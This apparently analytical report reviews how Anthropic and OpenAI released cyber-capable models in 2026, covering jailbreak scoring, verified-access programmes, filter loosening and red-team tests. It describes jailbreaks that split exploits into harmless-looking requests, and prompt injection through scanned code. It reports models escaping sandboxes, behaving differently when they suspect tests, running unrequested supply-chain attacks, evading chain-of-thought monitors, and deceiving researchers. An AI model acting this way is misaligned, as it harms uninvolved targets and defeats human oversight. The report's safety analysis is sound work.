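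A jailbreak's severity score can therefore fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. This scoring is the right way to measure marginal risk, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of the full GPT-2 with a version it had already released. Once one company sells a capable model with poor filters, the same jailbreak scores lower on every other company's model, and the industry's standards can slip even though nobody decided to lower them.

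Amazon's jailbreak would apparently score CJS-0 based on Anthropic's evidence that other public models could do everything in the report. The government, however, had shut down two models over the jailbreak. The scale could have resolved this disagreement only if both sides had first agreed whether to score the answers Amazon got or the worst answers someone could get with the same technique.

Resilient Cyber objects that the scale ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that can change a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot. It also argues that companies shouldn't own the scales that grade their own products, and warns that competing scales could leave security staff translating between them. Its author helped found a rival scoring project, but the point about ownership is still good, particularly because a lower score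 makes a developer look better.

The think tank CNAS published a different set of criteria in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), four days before Anthropic announced its own. CNAS proposed also scoring depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth, although AISI's testing of Fable 5 found that single answers were much easier to get than complete attacks. CNAS would also have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models, which would avoid relying on the developer's own comparison.

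In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

### Withdrawal as a tool

Within hours of the order, Anthropic switched off a model it had released to hundreds of millions of people. Such a sudden withdrawal can break software that depends on the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses to check whether their internal tools were calling either model without their staff realising.

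The shutdown also took more from defenders than from attackers. The selected organisations lost Mythos 5, which answered hacking requests and which most of them were using to secure important software. Ordinary criminals lost only a model that blocked most such requests. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 waited two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to other partners, including those abroad. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Defenders could still use Opus 4.8, however, and nobody seems to have measured how many repairs the shutdown delayed.

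It may still be right to switch a model off while somebody investigates. Let p be the chance that a reported jailbreak unlocks the dangerous ability, H the harm that one more day of access would then cause, and D the cost of a day without the model. Suspension is worthwhile while

p × H > D.

If H is 50 times D, the cut-off is a 2% chance. A credible but vague warning on a Friday evening might justify an estimate of 10%, which is high enough to suspend the model. If testing over the weekend lowered the estimate to 1%, the model should return on Monday. Lutnick's order set no date for such a review. The government might have had good reasons to keep Fable 5 offline for longer, especially if the NSA really had found other ways past the safeguards, but it never stated them publicly.

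Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria he would use to lift the controls and who would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). When he let Mythos 5 return eight days later, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and reserved the right to change the terms. On 30 June he cited his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Neither explanation would help another developer work out what it had to do.

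Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every leading developer from releasing anything new. That is true if the rule covers all models, but the government could reasonably apply a stricter rule to the few that are too dangerous to release without filters. It hadn't announced either rule. In April, AISI had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, but Fable 5 was still the first model to face such an order. GPT-5.5 was weaker at hacking, which might justify the difference, but there was no written policy to that effect.

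Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases and asked for a clear legal process for doing so. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules. Until then, he said, the government had "tools at our disposal" if companies didn't follow the voluntary testing process in President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

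## Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 (July to November 2026): more verified users, fewer blocked requests

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, its filters blocked more harmless requests than before, and only some American organisations got Mythos 5 back. Over the next four months Anthropic widened access to both. It built Mythos 5 into a finished security product, opened Mythos-class models to more verified users, and narrowed what the public filters block. While loosening these controls, it also twice replaced the underlying model with a stronger one.

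| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic opened | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Opus 5, which may search source code for flaws | Public |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 inside Claude Security | Enterprise customers |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, which may also search source code for flaws | Public |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 for biology research | First participants in a new verification programme |
| Between September and early November | Applications for Mythos 5.1 for cyber work | Security teams |
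| 9 November | Fable 5.2, with fewer blocks | Public |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Verified organisations |

### Findings without access to the model

Claude Security scans a company's software for flaws. A user chooses a code repository, and Mythos 5 searches it and returns a list of findings, each with a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. Users never prompt Mythos 5 directly, and for help applying a fix, they can use only the models their company already had access to.

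Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because an attacker can keep trying to steer the model towards harm. Claude Security gives an attacker nowhere to enter a request for an exploit, so no filter has to recognise that request in every possible disguise.

A list of unpatched flaws is still useful to an attacker. Anthropic says the product is for code that customers own, but it didn't explain in the announcement how it would detect a customer who uploads someone else's code. A criminal with an Enterprise account could copy an open-source project into a repository, collect the findings, and write the exploits by hand or with another model.

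The extra risk from this is probably small, because the public could already use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws. In Anthropic's test on about 830 entry points to open-source programs, Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of trials and Mythos 5 in 80.0%. Mythos 5 was much better at turning flaws into attacks, with 13 complete takeovers to Opus 5's 4, but Claude Security doesn't offer that capability. The programs in the test all had known crashes, so the result is weak evidence about subtler flaws.

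Someone could also hide instructions in a software library being scanned, telling the model to overlook a flaw or suggest a harmful patch. Human approval helps only if the reviewer notices the problem.

Anthropic also began working with security companies to run Mythos 5 inside their products. Those products could reach hospitals and utilities, which Ee and Kraprayoon argued need finished tools more than they need a model. But safety depends partly on how each partner builds its product. If a product passed any question a user typed to Mythos 5, that user would in effect have direct access to the model. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model to its intended task, but it doesn't describe them.

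On the same day, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The fund provides Claude credits, which can help write and check patches but don't pay volunteer maintainers for the hours they spend reviewing those patches.

### Who gets verified access

The Cyber Verification Program started by loosening the filters on Opus models for security professionals, and by August it covered Sonnet models too. Cymulate, a security company, joined in July for work that included simulating attacks and checking whether flaws were exploitable. In June Anthropic had said it planned to use the programme to give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks, but on 1 September the programme still didn't include Mythos. By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, security teams could apply for the Mythos models as well.

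Applicants must be doing legitimate security work on systems they have permission to protect. Anthropic doesn't explain how it confirms this. One applicant, in a post copied on bubbles.town, compared the programme to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Critical infrastructure operators that meet strict security requirements can still get Mythos through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic is expanding with the US government.

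The Life Sciences Verification Program serves the same purpose for biologists, whose research questions Fable passes to an Opus model. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by 1 September. Participants get filters designed for professional research, but all other safeguards stay on, so a verified biologist can use Mythos to design proteins but not to write exploits.

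A vetting mistake could be especially harmful in biology. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, though it doesn't think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

It is less clear what verified cyber users still can't do. Anthropic says its filters block high-risk dual-use requests "at general access" and prohibited ones throughout, which implies verified users can get exploits but not ransomware. Yet Anthropic also says its tests of Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off reflect what cyber users of Mythos can get. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as having none of Fable's restrictions, while Anthropic calls its safeguards "more permissive". Whether any requests are still blocked matters if a verified user is dishonest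 or loses control of an account.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many organisations it has admitted to either programme, or how many it has turned away. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* doesn't mention that limit, but it doesn't say that foreign organisations have joined either.

Anthropic still normally keeps Mythos users' traffic for 30 days. For companies that can't accept this, it is building Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer would store the traffic in its own cloud, where automated monitoring would run, and by default the customer's own staff would do any human review. The system could catch a rogue employee or a stolen account, but if the company were the attacker, its staff would be reviewing their own employer's conduct.

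In November this system was still in private testing. Until it is ready, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program whose traffic Anthropic was already not storing can keep that arrangement with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic may therefore have the shortest records for some of the customers with the loosest filters.

### Fewer blocks on public models

Anthropic expected Opus 5 to block about 85% fewer requests than Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. It let the public search source code for flaws, but still blocked exploit writing, simulated break-ins and searches of compiled programs. (A compiled program is the finished version that users install. People who search one for flaws often don't have the source code, which makes them more likely to be attackers.)

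The same rule applied to Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its programming tool, Claude Code, should see about 60% fewer cyber blocks per session than with Fable 5, and that the biology filters now block 85% fewer harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Commercial pressure probably contributed to these reductions. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the blocks.

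The 60% drop in blocked requests combines two changes. Anthropic's filters made fewer mistakes, and Anthropic also began allowing a whole kind of request it had blocked, which reduces blocks even if the classifier is no more accurate. It is also unclear which level of blocking the 60% is measured from, because Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's cyber filters in July after Amazon's report. If that raised the number of blocks by a quarter and Anthropic measured from there, a 60% cut would leave half as many as at launch.

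*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If nearly all blocked requests were in those two areas, cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's total. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5.

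Two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of the original cyber blocks. This figure is rough because Anthropic measured the cuts on different products, but it is close to the level planned for Opus 5. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* also describes Fable 5.2's cyber safeguards as similar to those on the newer Opus 5.5. In September Anthropic said it filtered Fable 5.1 more strictly than Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 had greater cyber skills, but most of that extra filtering seems to have gone by November.

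Anthropic had also loosened its rule about finding flaws. In July its high-risk category included searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. From September it let anyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, however subtle. This added little risk at first, because in Anthropic's test Mythos 5.1, the same model without the cyber filters, was no better than Opus 5 at finding flaws.

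The comparison with Opus 5.5 is less reassuring for Mythos 5.2, which found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws, while Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos 5.2 found. But Mediasat notes that Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were roughly level on Anthropic's other tests.

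### Did the filters get weaker?

A fall in blocked requests doesn't show whether the filters still stop attacks. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 10,000 requests in a day, 50 of them from attackers. Fable 5.2 might block 4,500 of the same requests, and those could include all 50 attacks or none. To find out, testers would have to attack both sets of filters.

Anthropic reran its automated attacker on Fable 5.1 and found the model about as hard to beat as Fable 5. It also paid two companies to attack the filters and had a third, Gray Swan, run an automated attack.

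| Tester | Effort against Fable 5.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful answers to two, both dual-use |
| Gray Swan | 24 pieces of code with known flaws | Flaws identified, but no working exploits |

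In ten sessions, Trajectory Labs' testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the goal. Four of the sessions produced a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. In one of those four, Fable 5.1 wrote some parts of the exploit in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them.

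A filter that checks one conversation at a time will struggle to stop this, because Anthropic means to allow each piece. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, which would make the technique harmless. But it doesn't report testing that expectation by giving the weaker model the same tasks by itself.

These results support the claim that Fable 5.1's filters were about as strong as Fable 5's against the attacks that Anthropic and its contractors tried. However, Anthropic doesn't list AISI among the testers of the new filters, although AISI had broken Fable 5's filters within hours. A missed attack had also become more dangerous, since Mythos 5.1 wrote working Firefox exploits in 98.0% of trials, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5.

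Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. The September tests can't confirm this, because Anthropic has since cut blocked requests by more than half. Testing the claim would require running the same attacks on both versions, plus new attacks aimed at what Fable 5.2 now allows.

### Ratings without a stopping point

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below its higher cyber tier and its higher biology threshold, as it had Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz broadly agreed with the biology placement but asked what results would have changed Anthropic's mind. In one exercise, graders estimated that the biology work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Outsiders don't know how high these numbers would have to go for Anthropic to restrict the model further.

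Mowshowitz objected more strongly to the rating for AI research. The threshold is whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.88 times, with a plausible range of 1.62 to 2.28, but judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold. The day after the release, it disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the result depends heavily on whether Anthropic is rating one model or its overall direction.

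### How the models behave

Anthropic learns something about customers by verifying them, but not what the model will do while working for them. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after incidents during cyber evaluations. It also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of permission somewhat more readily than Opus 5. This is a problem in a model for security work, because a criminal can claim to be an authorised tester. According to Mediasat, hackers had used a similar trick in August, when they persuaded the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was a simulation and used it to attack seven companies.

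Behaviour improved sharply on another measure. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall is far too large to be chance, though these are not rates for ordinary work.

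The lower escape rate might partly reflect better recognition of tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in half the tasks and never escaped in those, it would have escaped in 6.2% of the rest. That would still be a big improvement on Mythos 5.1, but if it suspected a test in nine tasks out of ten, it would have escaped in 31% of the rest.

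Anthropic also relies on studies of the model's internal workings, records of its use inside the company, and outside tests by AISI, METR and Frontier Design. Records of customers' work would be especially useful, because real work gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But Anthropic can't review traffic it doesn't keep, including that of some verified Mythos 5.2 users.

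## OpenAI and Google in 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4

While Anthropic was choosing who could use Mythos, OpenAI was selling its strongest models to the public and letting verified security workers use them for more than other customers could. This began in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could make hacking much easier to scale up, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. On 1 September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the next level, "Critical", and OpenAI began releasing it two days later.

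### Checking who the customer is

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a pilot that based access on identity and trust. Individuals could verify their identity to face fewer obstacles in security work, and companies could request the same for a whole team. Researchers doing more advanced work needed an invitation, according to daily.dev. The model's normal refusals still applied to everyone else.

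OpenAI then trained models specifically for security work and offered them to smaller groups.

| Month in 2026 | What verified users gained | Who qualified |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex with fewer obstacles | Verified individuals, approved teams, invited researchers |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Top tiers, after further checks that they were defenders |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Invited security researchers |
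| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users of the Daybreak Red tier |
| September | Astra for advanced security work | A small group of testers, with the Daybreak Blue tier to follow |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI wanted objective criteria, including strong identity checks, so that legitimate defenders of any size could qualify. For the lower tiers, these criteria are fairer than Anthropic's unexplained choice of Glasswing partners, because a freelancer can pass an identity check as easily as a Cisco employee. The invitation-only tier that Vaughan (2026) describes in *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* again raises the complaint that developers pick favoured customers.

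An identity check also proves only who somebody is. A verified user could still point the model at a server they have no permission to test, so OpenAI needs to see what its verified users do. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its cyber models where it couldn't see this, such as for customers whose data it doesn't store. Anthropic was less strict in November, when it let some verified customers use Mythos 5.2 without storing their traffic.

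OpenAI launched Daybreak, its counterpart to Project Glasswing, in May and split it into two tiers in August, according to WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with filters adjusted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers the specialised cyber models.

Sixteen companies, including Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, can use these models on their clients' systems, but the clients don't get access to the models. Anthropic's Claude Security also doesn't give customers direct access to the model, but OpenAI's version puts a security firm between OpenAI and the client. The safeguards vary with each contract, according to Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026). One client may get logging and human oversight of every test while another gets less, so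 an outsider can't judge the whole programme from the list of possible protections.

### What verification unlocks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often two models completed cybersecurity requests with and without Daybreak Blue. The general version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small attack that shows a flaw is real, and with Daybreak Blue it completed 90%. For Astra the figures were 2.4% and 92%. On simulated attacks for testing a company's defences, Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Daybreak Blue, both models completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws.

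With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's models still completed few of the most advanced requests. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0% of requests in one OpenAI test, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. TechRadar describes these as defenders' usual requests to analyse code and find flaws. That description seems inconsistent with the 100% in the system card, so the figures probably come from OpenAI's separate test of advanced requests, on which Astra with Daybreak Blue completed 3.5%.

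OpenAI therefore put its loosest filters on an older model and kept tighter ones on Astra. This limits the damage a dishonest verified user can do, but a defender who needs both Astra's skill and permission to write a complex exploit has to wait.

### The August warning

The attackers in July's Hugging Face break-in were OpenAI agents taking a hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, apparently not Astra, and that OpenAI took days to discover what the agents had done.

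On 7 August OpenAI said separately, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

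OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, such as requirements for isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

Three days later OpenAI gave Daybreak Red users GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in. This was consistent with its framework, under which it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. But checking users' identities did nothing to prevent failures like the break-in, which involved no malicious user.

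OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Many other Astra projects remained paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems.

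OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff couldn't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they were expected to stop the work. An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, but responding within an hour is much better than noticing after days. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, which suggests OpenAI took the problem seriously.

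Earlier staged releases restricted customers' access, but with Astra, OpenAI also restricted its own researchers. A limited group inside the company used the model for an initial period before OpenAI let others use it for programming.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI announced the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its experts had asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system without any hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

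Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had taken full control in about half the cases. OpenAI suspects that Astra remembered some of the flaws from its training data. Astra's success rate was 31.5% on a newer set of 20 flaws disclosed after that data ended.

The security company Irregular found less evidence for the rating. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition refers to many hardened systems, and its own experts had demonstrated attacks on two, so the rating looks somewhat cautious. That caution is sensible, because a lower rating would have meant weaker safeguards on a model that could already break into a current browser.

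### What Astra had to satisfy before release

OpenAI wanted protection both against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. For the second risk, it required the model to behave well and a backup system to stop it if it didn't.

| Condition | Main evidence OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Safeguards robustly stop malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems or running complete attacks | Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol; four outside companies found no serious jailbreaks |
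| The model meets a very high standard of behaviour | No attacks on forbidden targets in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them 55% of the time; about half as many serious flags in simulated work |
| Other safeguards quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model | Monitors read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task |

The share of jailbreak attacks that worked fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement. OpenAI measured this without the classifiers that also protect Astra when customers use it, so the full system should do better. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train the model, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise them. But the prompts were designed to beat earlier models, and a real attacker would adapt to the new one.

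OpenAI's own search for new jailbreaks did find some that got the model to help write exploits. OpenAI added fixes and was still testing them against new attacks when it published the system card. The four outside companies could see which layer of safeguards had blocked each attempt, which ordinary attackers can't. Their failure to find a serious jailbreak is therefore decent evidence that the safeguards work, but OpenAI's account of their tests omits how long they spent.

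OpenAI could also adjust Astra's strictness for individual users. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses most dual-use requests, while verified defenders get a less restrictive one. This is more precise than one filter for the whole public, but it depends on OpenAI correctly judging who is risky.

*Path to Astra* gives no number for any of the conditions. OpenAI said the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its leadership made the decision after advice from an internal safety group. Outsiders can see that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly every test, but they can't tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would have delayed the release.

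### Why misuse filters don't settle the model's own conduct

Suppose a hospital hires a security contractor that OpenAI has verified to find out whether an intruder could get into its booking system, and the contractor gives the job to Astra. The system is well defended, but it installs updates from a small software company. Astra could complete the job by breaking into that company and planting a malicious update, but it would be attacking a company that never agreed to a test.

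Filters against misuse are designed to stop users who want something harmful, and this user doesn't. Verification doesn't help either, because the contractor is honest. The classifiers might still block the attack if they detect exploit code in Astra's output, regardless of the user's intent. But OpenAI loosens those classifiers for verified defenders to let them write exploits. The customers with the best reasons to use Astra for hacking therefore have the least protection of this kind against unauthorised attacks.

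AISI tested for an attack much like this one. It ran a pre-release version of Astra on cyber tasks in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, although nobody had asked for it and the targets were out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI reported the result on 28 September, after OpenAI had released Astra.

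This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models almost impossible hacking problems and planted easier, off-limits targets in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI built this test after the Hugging Face break-in, which involved the same kind of problems.

Both results can be right, because the two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. Skill also matters, since a model completes an unauthorised attack only if it tries and succeeds. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol tried the supply-chain attack in half of AISI's runs and succeeded in one of every eight attempts, while Astra tried it in 35% of runs and succeeded in five of every six attempts. These invented numbers would give exactly the rates AISI found, with Astra trying the attack less often but completing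 it nearly five times as often. A developer that measures only how often a model attempts an attack will miss this difference.

OpenAI's classifiers and monitors would normally be running, so AISI's rate isn't an estimate of what happens to customers. Six days after the launch, OpenAI also added a caveat to its own results that a test with no observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. In another OpenAI test, Astra tried to get around warnings such as "access denied" in 19% of runs, down from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

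### Can the monitors catch it?

Apart from training, OpenAI's main protection against unauthorised actions is a monitor that reads Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and tracks its actions. If the monitor detects a serious problem, it can pause the task. Customers in ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI warned that the monitor could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

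The monitor runs alongside the task instead of approving each step in advance, so Astra may finish a harmful action before the monitor intervenes. Some API requests also can't be linked to earlier ones, and for these the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the task.

Astra is harder to monitor than the model it replaced. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one comparison, with reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

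OpenAI found this mostly by instructing Astra to hide things, which is different from Astra doing so unprompted. It has also seen no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text. Still, the second and third conditions for release were meant to back each other up, and the pair is weaker if the model's reasoning becomes less informative when its behaviour most needs checking.

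Like Mythos 5.2, Astra may behave better when it detects a possible test. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 tasks from its own programming work and found 53% fewer serious flags than for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks given to both models, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 8.8% of the time, versus 2.6% for Sol. The 8.8% rate is too low to explain the drop in flags by itself, unless the risky tasks were also the ones that looked most like tests or Astra's written reasoning didn't show all of its test awareness.

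### What OpenAI opened after 3 September

OpenAI gave Astra to selected customers first and said that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it over the coming days. Outsiders had waited nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, but most of the delay with Astra came before any customer had access. The general version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws but blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

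OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to expand it through Daybreak Blue. *Path to Astra* doesn't say when that would happen or what the testers had to find first. Individuals who want to use Daybreak Blue must turn on extra account security, which makes it harder to steal a verified user's access.

On launch day OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The training and support should help the understaffed hospitals and utilities that Ee and Kraprayoon had in mind. By early October, OpenAI was inviting defenders to apply for the credits on its *Daybreak* page. But the credits could go mostly to organisations that already have large security teams, so the size of the budget doesn't show how much protection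 it will provide.

On 29 September, one day after AISI published its result, OpenAI expanded Astra's use in a different way by launching "dots", agents that run continuously. Each has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can follow up on work by email, text message and Slack. This gave Astra more chances to act without a person watching.

OpenAI had tested whether strangers could hijack these agents by sending them malicious emails. No attack succeeded in 100 simulated runs with 166 attack emails each, so it is unlikely that attacks would succeed in more than about 3% of such runs, at least for the kinds of attack OpenAI tried. The test is weaker evidence about whether an agent might exceed its instructions without an attacker, which is the problem AISI had found.

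### GPT-6.1 Astra: a decision not to widen

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled the launch in late September because the model didn't reliably follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also reports that the model didn't meet safety standards. Researchers had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would make such faults more dangerous.

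The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI's release process can stop a release. With GPT-2 and DALL·E 2, OpenAI had never found what it considered a reason to stop. This time it acted on the model's own behavior, which verifying customers would not have fixed. The decision cost OpenAI less than it might have, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI didn't publish the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

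OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This change addresses break-ins during training, but it doesn't show that the new model reports its work accurately to users. Inaccurate reporting was another of OpenAI's stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's report covers the new model's results on professional work and its cost but gives no score for the behaviour that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released.

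OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra through its API and to ChatGPT subscribers on several plans, including Plus. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that OpenAI tightened its limits on risky cyber requests at the same time. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public that was rated High for its ability to speed up AI research.

GPT-6.2 Sol came out on the same day and was also rated Critical in cyber, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It costs $2 per million input tokens, a quarter of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. In September OpenAI had rated the previous generation's Sol only High. Eleven weeks after the first Critical model went to selected customers, people could therefore buy one as an everyday assistant, and almost only the filters kept them from using its hacking skills.

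### Google's restricted start

Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and limited access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each begun a major release in 2026 with a restricted group.

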